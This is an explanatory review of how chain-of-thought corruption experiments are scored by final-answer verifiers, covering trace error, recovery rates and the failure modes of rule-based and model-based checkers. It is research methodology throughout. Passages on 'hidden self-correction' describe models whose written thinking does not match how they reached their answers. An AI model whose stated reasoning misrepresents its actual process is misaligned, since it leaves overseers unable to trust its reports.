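# Final-answer verification as a measure of correct reasoning in chain-of-thought experiments

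## What a final-answer check can and cannot show about reasoning

Chain-of-thought reasoning means having a language model write out intermediate steps before it states an answer. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, and the steps it writes become part of the text it uses to predict the rest. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that including a few worked examples with steps in the prompt more than doubled the largest models' scores on a set of grade-school word problems. Researchers have since experimented on the steps themselves. In a corruption experiment, they alter part of what a model has written, let the model finish, and measure how often it still ends with the correct answer. They usually check only the final answer, so interpreting the results depends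 on what a correct answer is evidence of.

Wei and colleagues give the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. When prompted to answer at once, the model gives 27. When prompted with a worked example, it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and that 3 + 6 = 9, and it answers 9. The steps before the answer are the model's trace, or chain of thought, and the 9 is its final answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing models, each with a reference answer that the benchmark's makers consider correct, here also 9. A verifier is a program or model that decides whether the final answer is correct, usually by comparing it with the reference answer. A judge is a model that grades the reasoning. It has to check the subtraction and the addition, and also whether subtracting and then adding is the right way to solve the problem.

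The literature does not use "verifier" and "judge" consistently. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) uses "verifier" for a trained model that scores whole solutions, and selects the highest-scoring of 100 attempts. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) uses "judge" for a model that decides whether an answer is correct, whether or not it sees the reasoning.

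### Why experimenters check answers

For the apple problem, the verifier compares two numbers, but comparing expressions takes slightly more work. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) used an algebra software library so that 1/√3 and √3/3 counted as the same answer. They marked a solution correct when its final answer matched, whatever the quality of the steps before it. Once someone has written the reference answers, this kind of check can run without a person. It takes very little computation per solution, and a fixed program always gives the same result for the same answer, so a second laboratory can repeat the measurement.

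Grading steps is slower than checking final answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) could label final answers automatically but had no simple way to do the same for steps, so it used hired human labelers. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step grades for solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems, took over 500 hours to grade, and most of the annotators had advanced graduate training in mathematics.

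Experts can also disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions that three frontier models wrote for 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions. They labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. In their pilot study, six annotators scored the same 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 86% on whether the trace contained an error, and only 43% on which step was the first false one.

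### Three questions and one verdict

A verifier checks only whether the final answer is right, not whether the written steps are sound or whether they produced the answer, though readers often take a pass to establish all three. Even the result for the answer depends on the reference answer and the matching rules, so *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) recommends that claims of correctness state the extraction method, the verifier's version, the filtering rule and the verifier's known failure modes. Reference answers can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

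A correct final answer does not show that the reasoning is sound. Suppose the model had written that 23 − 20 = 4 and that 4 + 6 = 9. Both lines are false, but the errors cancel and the verifier passes the 9. A trace is flawed if it has at least one false or unsupported step, whatever its final answer. How many traces count as flawed depends on the grading rules, which differ between studies. In their physics study, Yeadon and colleagues count any false claim, even one the model makes while exploring an approach it later drops, but they do not fail a step merely because its justification is incomplete. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, treat skipping essential steps as an error but let annotators disregard minor slips that do not affect the answer. A terse but true derivation could therefore pass in the physics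 study and fail in the mathematics study, while a minor false remark that does not affect the answer could fail in the first and pass in the second.

Even a sound trace may have played no part in producing the answer. A model that met the apple problem in training could produce the 9 from memory and write two correct lines of arithmetic that it never used. Conversely, the two cancelling errors may be exactly how the model got to 9. Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought suggests how a model might have arrived at an answer, but they left open what computation supports it. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* makes the same point with the phrase "suggestive evidence, not proof of mechanism". A judge that finds no error in the steps does not help here, because it checks only the text and not the computation that produced the answer. To learn about the computation, experimenters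 have to intervene, for example by changing the steps and watching whether the answer changes.

### The answer against the trace

A grader can record separately whether a trace's answer is right and whether its steps are sound. The 18 experts who labelled solutions for *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing verifiers in mathematics and engineering, did roughly this. They gave each solution one label for its outcome and a second that was positive only if the answer was right and the reasoning was sound and correctly derived it. "Derived" here refers to the logic of the written steps, not to what happened inside the model. Combining the judgements of answer and steps gives four kinds of case. The counts below are invented for a batch of 100 traces and a verifier that never misjudges an answer.

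| | Trace sound | Trace flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right (check passes) | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Answer wrong (check fails) | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Of the 70 traces the check passes, 60, or 86%, are sound. A trace picked at random would be sound 65% of the time, so a pass is some evidence of sound reasoning. The check is weaker as a way to catch bad reasoning, because it passes 10 of the 35 flawed traces, or 29%. Yeadon and colleagues labeled real traces, of which 130 had a right answer and no error, 24 had a right answer and an error, and 83 had a wrong answer. An answer check would pass 154 of those traces, 84% of them sound, and it would pass 22% of the flawed ones.

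The 5 traces classed as sound but with a wrong answer are sound only up to the stated answer. In the apple problem, such a trace would correctly state that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, then give the answer as 6. A grader who counts the stated answer as a step will call these traces flawed, and the check then passes 10 of 40 flawed traces, or 25%, even though the traces themselves haven't changed. In the physics data, all 83 wrong answers came with an error in the trace, so the corresponding cell is empty.

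The table does not show whether the steps produced the answer. The model could have had its answer before writing any steps in any number of the 60 traces with correct answers and sound steps.

### Verifier mistakes and the phrase "false positive"

Real verifiers make mistakes about answers. A false accept occurs when a verifier or judge passes something that should fail, and a false reject when it fails something that should pass. A verifier's sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Both are 100% for the invented batch. Suppose an experimenter uses the same verdicts to test for sound reasoning. The check passes 60 of the 65 sound traces, so its sensitivity is 92%, and it rejects 25 of the 35 flawed traces, so its specificity is 71%. Both figures are lower only because the experimenter has changed what the verdicts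 are supposed to detect.

Some studies count errors as the positives, which reverses the definitions. Yeadon and colleagues, who test models as detectors of faulty reasoning, define sensitivity as the share of flawed traces that the detector flags. Under that convention, the 92% and the 71% in the invented batch swap.

The phrase "false positive" is more confusing, because researchers use it for different things. In the inference-scaling study by Wang and colleagues, a false positive is a right answer with flawed reasoning, and the false positive rate is the share of such cases among the answers that passed the automatic check. For the invented batch that is 10 out of 70, or 14%, and the verifier has made no mistake about any of them. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), the false positives are mistakes by a checker that decides whether the reasoning justifies the answer. The researchers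 found 10 solutions that it had accepted although an important step was missing. An appendix to *Generative Verifiers* (2024) mixes the two senses within a few lines. It attributes "false negatives" to an imperfect answer checker, then applies "false positives" to solutions that reach the right answer by a wrong path, even though the checker may have compared those answers correctly. It is safer to use "flawed traces with right answers" for the first sense, and to keep "false accept" and "false reject" for mistakes by a verifier or judge at its own task.

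A reported error rate may also use a different denominator from the one in its definition. Tu and colleagues call false accepts "overconfidence" and false rejects "conservativeness", and define overconfidence as the proportion of incorrect answers that the judge passes. In one of their tests, a small model judged answers to factual questions. Of those answers, 23.2% were correct, and the reported overconfidence was 38.2%. That figure, the conservativeness of 3.6% and the 58.2% of cases in which the judge was correct add up to exactly 100%, so the overconfidence figure must be a share of all answers. As a share of the wrong answers, it would be about 50%.

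### Final-answer error and trace error

Researchers knew early on that bad reasoning can lead to a right answer. Cobbe and colleagues noted this in 2021, since they had trained their verifiers on labels that came only from final answers. Wei and colleagues read 50 right-answer traces by hand and found 2 that were right by coincidence. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured errors in answers and errors in reasoning separately, and compared training methods on both. They used GSM8K, the collection of grade-school word problems that Cobbe's group had released. Their final-answer error is the share of problems on which a method fails to give the correct answer. Their trace error is the share, among problems with correct final answers, on which at least one step is incorrect. In the invented batch, the final-answer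 error is 30% and the trace error is 14%.

They had a practical reason for restricting trace error to right answers. A teacher who wants worked solutions for students can easily filter out wrong answers, so the remaining concern is faulty solutions with right answers. In one of their examples, a man changes his face mask two times whenever he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The problem asks how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly calculates that he uses 6 masks a day. It then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", but it multiplies 6 by 2 and gets the right answer, 12.

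The main comparison was between a model trained to imitate whole solutions written by people and a model trained on those of its own attempts that reached the correct final answer. When each model took a majority vote over 96 samples, their final-answer error rates were close, at 22.3% for the first and 23.5% for the second. Their trace error rates were 11.4% and 19.8%, a difference that checking only final answers would have missed.

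Uesato and colleagues' best system reached a final-answer error of 12.7% and a trace error of 3.4%. The previous bests were 16.8% and 14.0%, but they came from different systems, and the one with the 14.0% trace error had a final-answer error of 25.6%. These results are for a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022 on school arithmetic, and are now mostly of historical interest. Uesato and colleagues expected correct reasoning and correct answers to occur together more often in mathematics than elsewhere, since a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer.

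Trace error rates are also much less certain than final-answer error rates. Every GSM8K answer is a whole number, so a computer can check final answers by matching strings. Annotators judged the traces by looking for the first "major mistake", meaning a step that contains incorrect information or that would have to be undone for the solution to succeed. Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed the qualifying test. The 19.8% trace error rate falls to 7.9% if both annotators must agree that a trace is flawed, and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. Under the same two rules, the 11.4% rate ranges from 4.8% to 18.0%, so the ranges overlap.

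Annotators agreed with each other on 87% of right-answer traces, but most of those traces were sound, so much of that agreement could have come about by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. On the training problems, which the researchers had chosen because the model's majority answer was wrong, kappa was 0.915 for naming the first incorrect step. The researchers explain the difference by saying that mistakes are usually clear-cut when the answer is wrong but can be subtle when it is right. They also print five randomly chosen traces that annotators had failed despite a right answer, and say they would have passed one of them, where the annotator had objected to a blank line before the answer.

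## How experiments with corrupted reasoning are scored by final answers

Uesato and colleagues graded traces that models wrote without interference. In a corruption experiment, the researchers write part of the trace themselves, and the verifier checks the answer the model reaches from there. The meaning of a pass then depends on how the researchers chose the problems, what they altered, and which unaltered runs they used for comparison.

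### From a solved problem to a verdict

Researchers often begin with problems that the model has already solved, because a wrong answer to a problem beyond its ability could not be attributed to the altered reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine reasoning models, which are trained to write a long trace before they respond. They chose 600 competition mathematics problems that had numerical answers and that all nine models had answered correctly. They also chose 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine had answered correctly. They let at most 20 of the mathematics problems share an answer, because the 20 most common answers had made up more than half of all responses and a model could have gained marks by guessing them.

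Von Recum and colleagues split each model's own trace at its blank lines, cut it at the break nearest to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, and discarded everything after it. At each cut they tried seven alterations. In two, which should be harmless, another model adds one correct step or rewords the whole trace so far. Two add noise, either random characters in the last step or a paragraph of Wikipedia in its place. The three adversarial alterations add a wrong step, insert a false mathematical fact, or replace the last step with the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic.

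The researchers then give the model the problem and the altered trace, as though the model had written the trace itself. They leave the thinking section open so that the model can continue reasoning before it answers. This requires access to the thinking text, so Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, could not test OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

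Models generate text with some randomness, so a single continuation is weak evidence. Von Recum and colleagues drew eight for each altered trace, or 168,000 per model in mathematics alone. Their main score is the share of problems on which at least five of the eight continuations end with the right answer. They also report the shares with at least one right and with all eight right. These scores can differ widely. If every continuation had an independent 80% chance of ending correctly, practically all problems would have at least one right answer, about 94% would have at least five, and about 17% would have all eight.

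Finally, a program extracts the answer from each continuation, and a verifier compares it with the reference answer. Some continuations may reach the length limit before they state an answer. If the researchers count those as wrong, the score combines failures to recover from the altered reasoning with failures to finish. Altering the reasoning can make continuations more likely to reach the limit. In tests by von Recum and colleagues, inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened every model's traces by more than half on average.

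### Accuracy drop, recovery rate and the need for a rerun

The accuracy drop is the share of problems the model gets right in the unaltered condition minus the share it gets right in the altered one. The recovery rate covers only the problems that it solved before the alteration:

recovery rate = P(correct after alteration | correct before)

The two can differ because the accuracy drop also counts problems that the model got wrong at first and solved after the alteration. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) also reports a ratio, which is accuracy with the altered trace divided by accuracy with the clean one. The paper appears to cap this ratio at 1, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 98% to 99% when arithmetic errors were introduced, but its ratio is reported as 1.000.

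None of these measures is easy to interpret unless the researchers also rerun the unaltered condition. Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 problems and has a 60% chance of solving each of the other 50. It solves about 80 on a first run. The invented counts below are for a second run, with and without an alteration.

| Second run | Right, of the 80 solved at first | Right, of the 20 failed at first | Accuracy |
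|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 68 | 12 | 80% |
| Altered | 64 | 8 | 72% |

After the alteration, the model again solves 64 of the 80 problems it had solved, a recovery rate of 80%. In an unaltered rerun, it solves 68 of them, or 85%, so the alteration accounts for a loss of 5 points, not 20. More generally, if the model solves problem *i* with probability pᵢ, the expected share of once-solved problems that it solves again without any alteration is Σpᵢ² / Σpᵢ. This equals 1 only if every pᵢ is 0 or 1.

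The rerun should also continue from the same point in the trace as the altered run. The first half of a successful trace may already contain most of the solution, so a model that continues from it could do better than one that starts with only the question.

Von Recum and colleagues argue that because every model had solved every problem, the errors they observed "arise only from interventions". Their selection favours easy problems, which makes chance failures rarer, but their scores suggest that some remain. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus has mean scores of 0.92 to 0.94 after a correct added step, depending on where the trace was cut, and 0.94 to 0.95 after a wrong one. Its traces also grew by similar amounts, about 400% after a correct step and 390% after a wrong one, while a correct step changed the other models' traces by 14% at most. The content of a correct step seems unlikely to do more damage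 than that of a wrong one, so some of Phi-4's failures probably come from being restarted mid-trace, or would have happened anyway.

The correct added step can serve as a rough control. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scores 0.82 when the researchers add a wrong step at the 10% cut, which is 18 points short of perfect. It scores 0.85 when they add a correct step at the same place. The two scores differ by about 3 or 4 points, so the other 15 need an explanation other than the step being wrong.

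Aravindan and Kejriwal ran a separate clean comparison for each of their five alterations. One shared baseline would have been inadequate, because Ministral 3B's accuracy with clean partial solutions ranged from 78% to 99% across these comparisons. They used 100 problems for each alteration, so one percentage point represents one problem.

### What happened after different alterations

Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 13 models the first steps of worked solutions to school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and asked them to finish. Changing the result of one equation lowered average accuracy from 96% to 78%. The five smallest models lost between 25 and 58 points, with the largest drop in Ministral 3B, from 80% to 22%. None of the other eight lost more than 8. Appending a false equation attributed to "the problem author" lowered average accuracy by 3 points, removing steps lowered it by 2, and adding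 superfluous remarks lowered it by less than 1. The paper's printed examples show that some of the partial solutions in these last three tests already contained the answer, so the model may only have had to copy it.

Arithmetic errors also clearly lowered accuracy in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write one error for each question and placed it at the start of the trace. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, gave the right final answer to 96% of GSM8K questions without the error and about 63% with it. On MATH500, a set of harder problems, its accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. These rates depend on the set-up. In a later experiment, which sampled answers with some randomness, the same model reached 77% on the GSM8K questions with errors.

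In the study by von Recum and colleagues, models usually reached the right answer even after a step meant to be wrong was inserted. On the mathematics problems, eight of the nine scored at least 0.9 at every cut. One possible reason is that they were continuing their own traces, which contained sound work before the cut. Another is that the inserted steps were not always wrong. A model was told to write a plausible but false next step, but the paper's printed example is true. The problem asks for a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times its original value when a 5 is placed in front of it. The supposedly wrong step says that the new number is 500 plus the original and is also 12 less than nine times the original. This is correct (the number is 64, and 564 = 9 × 64 − 12), so a model that goes on to the right answer has not recovered from an error. Aravindan and Kejriwal avoided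 this problem by changing an equation's result by rule, though this can produce errors that are easy to spot, such as 9 × 4 = 15.

Yang and colleagues found much larger losses. They began the model's thinking with a long stretch of text from elsewhere, rather than changing one step. The text was either rambling with no content, a trace for an unrelated question, a trace for a slightly different version of the question, or a wrong solution to the question itself. Their main tests used five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2,064 problems in mathematics, science and programming. All four kinds of text lowered accuracy, by up to 92% of its original value. Larger models were not always more resistant. When the researchers used only the first tenth of an unrelated trace, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

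Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, both after a wrong solution and after a full trace for a slightly different question. The models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy. In the printed example, the wrong solution ends by stating its answer, so a model could have failed by copying that line without following the reasoning.

Von Recum and colleagues object that a misleading start is less realistic than an error in a model's own trace, and closer to an attack through the prompt. The difference between the two designs probably explains much of the gap in results, but their own data include a similar failure. EXAONE-Deep-32B's score fell to 0.49 when one early step was replaced with an unrelated sentence, but was 0.99 after a deliberately wrong step at the same point.

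A model can also be led to a wrong answer by an altered trace that contains no error. In tests by von Recum and colleagues, rewording lowered accuracy more consistently than any other alteration. It removed many of the phrases in which the model questions its own work, and the models continued in the same assured style. About 15% of sentences expressed doubt in unaltered traces, compared with 8% after a rewording. A second model judged 92% to 98% of the rewordings equivalent to the originals, depending on the subject, so changes of meaning can explain only part of the effect.

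Changing the units, for example from 160 minutes to the equivalent 9,600 seconds, lowered average accuracy by about 9 points in Aravindan and Kejriwal's study. GPT-4o-mini answered 9,600 to a question that asked for minutes, so marking that answer wrong was fair. But the researchers warn that many of the questions name no unit. Some answers marked wrong on those questions may have been right, in which case the accuracy drop includes false rejects.

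### What decided that an answer was right

Yang and colleagues give the clearest account of their verifier. For most problems, a program extracted the answer by pattern matching, standardised its format and compared it with the reference answer. For programming problems, it ran the model's code against tests. The researchers checked 270 verdicts by hand, one for each combination of model, problem set and type of inserted text, and agreed with 268. An error rate this low cannot explain a fall of tens of points, but it could matter for a difference of one or two points, especially if altered traces lead a model to format its answers in unusual ways and the program misses more of them.

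Phan and colleagues use xVerify-0.5B-I, a small verifier model, and say they chose it partly because it needs no human annotation. For each output, they apply it separately to the conclusion of the thinking and to the final answer. Aravindan and Kejriwal count an answer as correct when it equals the reference answer. Von Recum and colleagues also count correct final answers. They restrict the mathematics problems to those with numerical answers, which makes them easier to check. The human checks they describe cover the rewordings and a model that labels expressions of doubt, not the final answers.

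| Study | Text the model continues from | Comparison | What people inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Recum and colleagues | Its own trace, usually with only the last step altered | The original correct run | Altered traces, 100 rewordings and 400 sentences for doubt |
| Yang and colleagues | Text from elsewhere at the start of its thinking | A fresh run on the same problems | 270 verdicts and 60 continuations |
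| Phan and colleagues | An arithmetic error at the start of its thinking | A run without the error | Individual examples |
| Aravindan and Kejriwal | Part of a worked solution | The same part without the alteration | Individual examples |

### Five routes to the same right answer

Even a perfect verifier of final answers cannot show that a trace is sound when researchers have inserted an error into it. A right answer shows only that the model recovered from the error. Most of the right answers in the physics data of Yeadon and colleagues came with sound traces, but none can in an experiment where every trace contains an inserted error and the grading rules count any false claim as a flaw. The recovery rate is then also the rate at which the answer check passes flawed traces, so the check catches fewer of them as models get better at recovering.

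For example, a shop has 6 boxes of 8 pens and sells 15, and the model must choose whether 23, 28, 33 or 38 pens are left. The model's original trace is 6 × 8 = 48, then 48 − 15 = 33. The experimenter cuts the trace after the first step and changes that step to 6 × 8 = 46. All five of these invented continuations end with the right answer, 33.

| Route | What the model writes next | Verdict | Error named? | 6 × 8 worked out again? | New steps true? |
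|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open correction | Wait, 6 × 8 is 48, not 46. 48 − 15 = 33. | Right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Silent correction | 48 − 15 = 33. | Right | No | No | Yes |
| Solving afresh | Five boxes hold 40 pens and the sixth makes 48. Selling 15 leaves 33. | Right | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cancelling error | 46 − 15 = 33. | Right | No | No | No |
| Guess | It is probably 33. | Right | No | No | No steps |

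The verdict is the same in every row, so it doesn't distinguish the routes. The three labels on the right distinguish all five, but someone has to read the continuation to assign them. The labels also describe only the text, so they don't show whether a model that writes 48 without comment noticed the error or ignored the trace and worked from the question. Researchers can investigate this by hiding either the trace or the question.

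All five traces would fail under the strict grading rules of Yeadon and colleagues, but the first three might pass under the more lenient rules of the inference-scaling study by Wang and colleagues. An experimenter can avoid some of the ambiguity by grading only the text after the cut. The first three continuations then pass, the one with the cancelling error fails, and the guess has no reasoning to grade.

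Yang and colleagues read 30 continuations in which their 70-billion-parameter model answered correctly after starting from the first tenth of an unrelated trace. In 16, the model openly recognised that it was working on the wrong question. In 9, it solved the actual question from scratch, but only in its response, after the thinking had ended. In the other 5, it was right by chance, for example on a multiple-choice question. In those last 14 cases, the thinking never returned to the question in a way that explains the answer. Because the sample is small, the true share of open corrections could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

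Phan and colleagues graded the conclusion of the thinking separately from the final answer, which let them label far more traces, though less precisely. On GSM8K questions with an inserted error, the models they call R1 ended their thinking on a wrong answer and then gave the right one in 55% to 78% of cases. These models corrected the error within the thinking in fewer than 6% of cases, so more than nine in ten of their recoveries came after the thinking had reached a wrong answer. In runs without an inserted error, a right answer followed a wrong conclusion no more than 1.9% of the time. Qwen3-4B recovered within its thinking on 43% of the questions and only afterwards on 20%.

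Phan and colleagues call the late recoveries "hidden self-correction" and take them as a sign that the model detects errors without saying so. In one of their examples, the inserted error is 3 + 4 = 6. The thinking carries the error through to $20, but the response gives the correct $18. Their two labels cannot distinguish silent correction from solving the problem again from scratch, since in both cases the thinking can end wrong and the response can be right. The labels also cannot distinguish an open correction within the thinking from a second error that cancels the first, because both lead to the right conclusion.

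The examples from Aravindan and Kejriwal show that it can be hard even for a reader to tell whether a model openly corrected an error or solved the problem again. Given a false result of $89, Gemini 3 Flash labeled it a typo and replaced it with $33. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the partial solution and correct any mistakes, then recalculated everything and reached the same total without identifying the wrong figure. Its response was partly an open correction and partly a new solution.

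Labeling expressions of doubt automatically takes less work than reading the traces, but it doesn't measure whether the reasoning is correct. The classifier used by von Recum and colleagues agreed closely with a majority of four human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87), although half of its 400 test sentences were model-written variations on typical expressions of doubt. The researchers found that doubt rose sharply after most alterations but was only slightly more common in traces that ended correctly. In one of their examples, the model writes "Wait" after a correct added step and then decides that the step is right. Yang and colleagues also read 30 failures and found that in 29 of them the model stopped at least once to question its reasoning, but checked only its work on the unrelated problem and never returned to the one it had to solve.

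## How a verifier decides whether a final answer is correct

A rule-based verifier finds the final answer in the model's output, rewrites it in a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. A model-based verifier is a language model that makes the comparison and may also find the answer. A mistake at any of these steps looks the same in an experiment's results as a mistake by the model under test.

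### Finding the answer and putting it in standard form

Researchers usually ask the model to put its final answer in a box, using a command from LaTeX, the typesetting language models use for mathematics. A program then extracts the contents of the last box. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on questions from many subjects. Its extraction program also looked for phrases such as "the solution is:", and the training penalised any output from which the program could extract no answer.

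Extraction also determines which of several candidate answers counts. If a model derives 12 but writes 21 in the box, the program takes 21. In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers against human labels, and they told the labellers to mark such an answer wrong.

The program then removes differences that should not matter, such as spaces, commas in large numbers and formatting commands. Some removals prevent one error but cause another. For example, a program that deletes units correctly matches "5" with "5 metres", but it also wrongly matches "160 seconds" with "160 minutes".

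### Comparing the answer with the reference

String matching accepts an answer only if it has the same characters as the reference. Symbolic comparison reads both as mathematical expressions and checks whether one minus the other simplifies to zero. A program can also compare numerical values and allow a small difference. It then accepts an answer *a* for a reference *r* if

|a − r| ≤ ε|r|

where ε is the tolerance. Math-Verify, an open-source library from the company Hugging Face, combines extraction, normalisation, symbolic comparison and numerical tolerances.

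No single tolerance suits every question. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which differ by about 0.04%. A tolerance of 0.1% treats them as equal, and a tolerance of one in a million doesn't. Either result can be correct, because an applied problem may expect a rounded value of π, while an exact computation does not allow one.

A model-based verifier usually receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and an instruction to decide whether the response's answer is equivalent to the reference. The table shows how each method treats four simple cases. Individual programs differ because each has its own normalisation rules. The last column shows what a competent model could do, though not every model does it.

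| Reference | Model's answer | String matching | Symbolic comparison | Model-based verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Rejects | Accepts | Should accept, unless the question asks for a fraction |
| {2, 5} | {5, 2} | Rejects | Accepts if it reads both as sets, rejects if it reads them as ordered lists | Can check in the question whether order matters |
| 6.79 Nm | 6.79 | Rejects | Accepts only if a rule removes the unit | Can check whether the question fixes the unit |
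| 1/2 | one half | Rejects | Rejects, unless a rule turns words into numbers | Should accept |

Real cases often combine several of these difficulties. Ma and colleagues report three correct answers that a verifier built on Math-Verify rejected. One gave work as 4.9 N·m where the reference had 4.9 J, which is the same quantity. Another listed the three coordinates of a line without writing "x =", "y =" and "z =" before them. The third put two pressures in a sentence and gave one as 26.32 where the reference had 26.3.

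Symbolic comparison can fail even when both answers are formulas. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems whose answers are equations, sets, matrices and similar objects. In one example, the symbolic comparison program did not match −4in with −4ni, because the symbols were in a different order and the reference answer used an upright i. In another, it did not match two equal infinite products, partly because one used *n* as its index and the other used *m*.

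### How often rule-based verifiers are wrong

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed measurements. The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of four collections of mathematics problems, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer matched the reference. They then tested three rule-based verifiers on the answers from one of the stronger models, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. VERL's verifier mostly matches strings, while Math-Verify and Qwen-Math's verifier can also interpret LaTeX. The researchers also ran a test with questions from WebInstruct-Verified, a collection by Ma and colleagues that includes subjects such as physics and finance.

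Each cell below gives precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and then recall (also called sensitivity), both as percentages.

| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 100 / 92 | 100 / 86 | 100 / 89 | 100 / 78 | 100 / 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 100 / 95 | 100 / 94 | 100 / 94 | 100 / 86 | 100 / 58 |
| Math-Verify | 100 / 95 | 100 / 94 | 99 or more / 95 | 99 / 88 | 98 / 47 |

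The verifiers were almost never wrong when they accepted an answer, but they rejected many correct ones, especially on the harder mathematics problems in Skywork-OR1 and on questions outside mathematics. One rejected answer was written as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference used the binomial symbol for "*n* choose 4". Another gave an angle as 45° instead of π/4. Huang and colleagues state an average recall of 86% in their introduction, but that matches only the average of VERL's four mathematics results. Math-Verify's average is 93%.

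Recall also fell as the tested models became stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex questions that only strong models can solve, and whose correct answers the rules often mark as wrong. Comparing a strong model with a weak one could therefore understate the difference between them.

High precision does not guarantee high specificity, because precision also depends on how many of the answers are right. Suppose a verifier has a recall of 88% and a precision of 99%. If 800 of 1,000 answers are right, it accepts 704 of them and about 7 of the 200 wrong ones, so its specificity is about 96%. If 950 are right, it accepts 836 of them and about 8 of the 50 wrong ones, so its specificity is about 83%. Corruption experiments can resemble the second case, since researchers often begin with problems that the model has already solved.

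Rejections are less reliable than acceptances. As a baseline, Huang and colleagues scored random guesses on the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. The guesses had an average precision of 17%, which implies that roughly one in six of these answers was right. This share would be larger if the model rarely made mistakes. With 950 right answers out of 1,000 and a recall of 95%, the verifier would reject about 48 right answers and at most 50 wrong ones, so about half of the rejected answers would be right.

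The problem is probably smaller in the experiments of von Recum and colleagues, who used only mathematics problems with numerical answers. Their selection of problems also helps if the same verifier had already passed a model's answer to each one, because this would have removed many of the questions whose answers the verifier cannot recognise.

GPT-4o's labels may also contain errors. Two people checked 1,000 of them, using the same instructions as GPT-4o, and agreed with it closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93). That agreement is close enough to establish that the rules reject 5% or 12% of right answers. The labels may not be accurate enough to distinguish a precision of 99% from one of 98%, since GPT-4o's mistakes may be about as common as the false accepts. The prompt also gave GPT-4o an answer that a program had already extracted, so the labels provide little evidence about mistakes in extraction.

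### What model-based verifiers add

A model-based verifier can recover some of the correct answers that a rule-based verifier rejects. Huang and colleagues tested this on the answers that Math-Verify did not accept, which are harder to judge than a typical sample. A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, smaller than the original, identified 59% of the correct answers among them, with a precision of 79%. The 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that Ma and colleagues trained for the task identified 86%, with a precision of 90%.

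Running Math-Verify first and then a small model on the answers Math-Verify rejects works better than using the small model alone. One 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted only 72% to 78% of correct answers when it checked all of them, partly because it generated too much reasoning on easy cases. With Math-Verify as the first step, this share, called recall, rose to between 90% and 98%. With the verifier from Ma and colleagues as the second step, recall on Skywork-OR1 reached 98%, compared with 88% for Math-Verify alone, while precision fell from 98.8% to 98.0%.

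Researchers also have to extract the verdict from a model-based verifier's output. When Li and colleagues limited verifiers' output to eight tokens (a few words), those that generate reasoning before a verdict returned no valid verdicts.

Tests on ordinary answers may not reveal a weakness in model-based verifiers that appears when they are used in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes many answers, a verifier scores them, and answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and measured its average score on six mathematics benchmarks. It scored 55.0 with Math-Verify as the verifier, and 57.3 when a small general-purpose model reviewed Math-Verify's rejections. Fine-tuning the small model on verification raised its recall on the rejected answers from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to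 73%, but the model trained with this verifier scored only 55.6.

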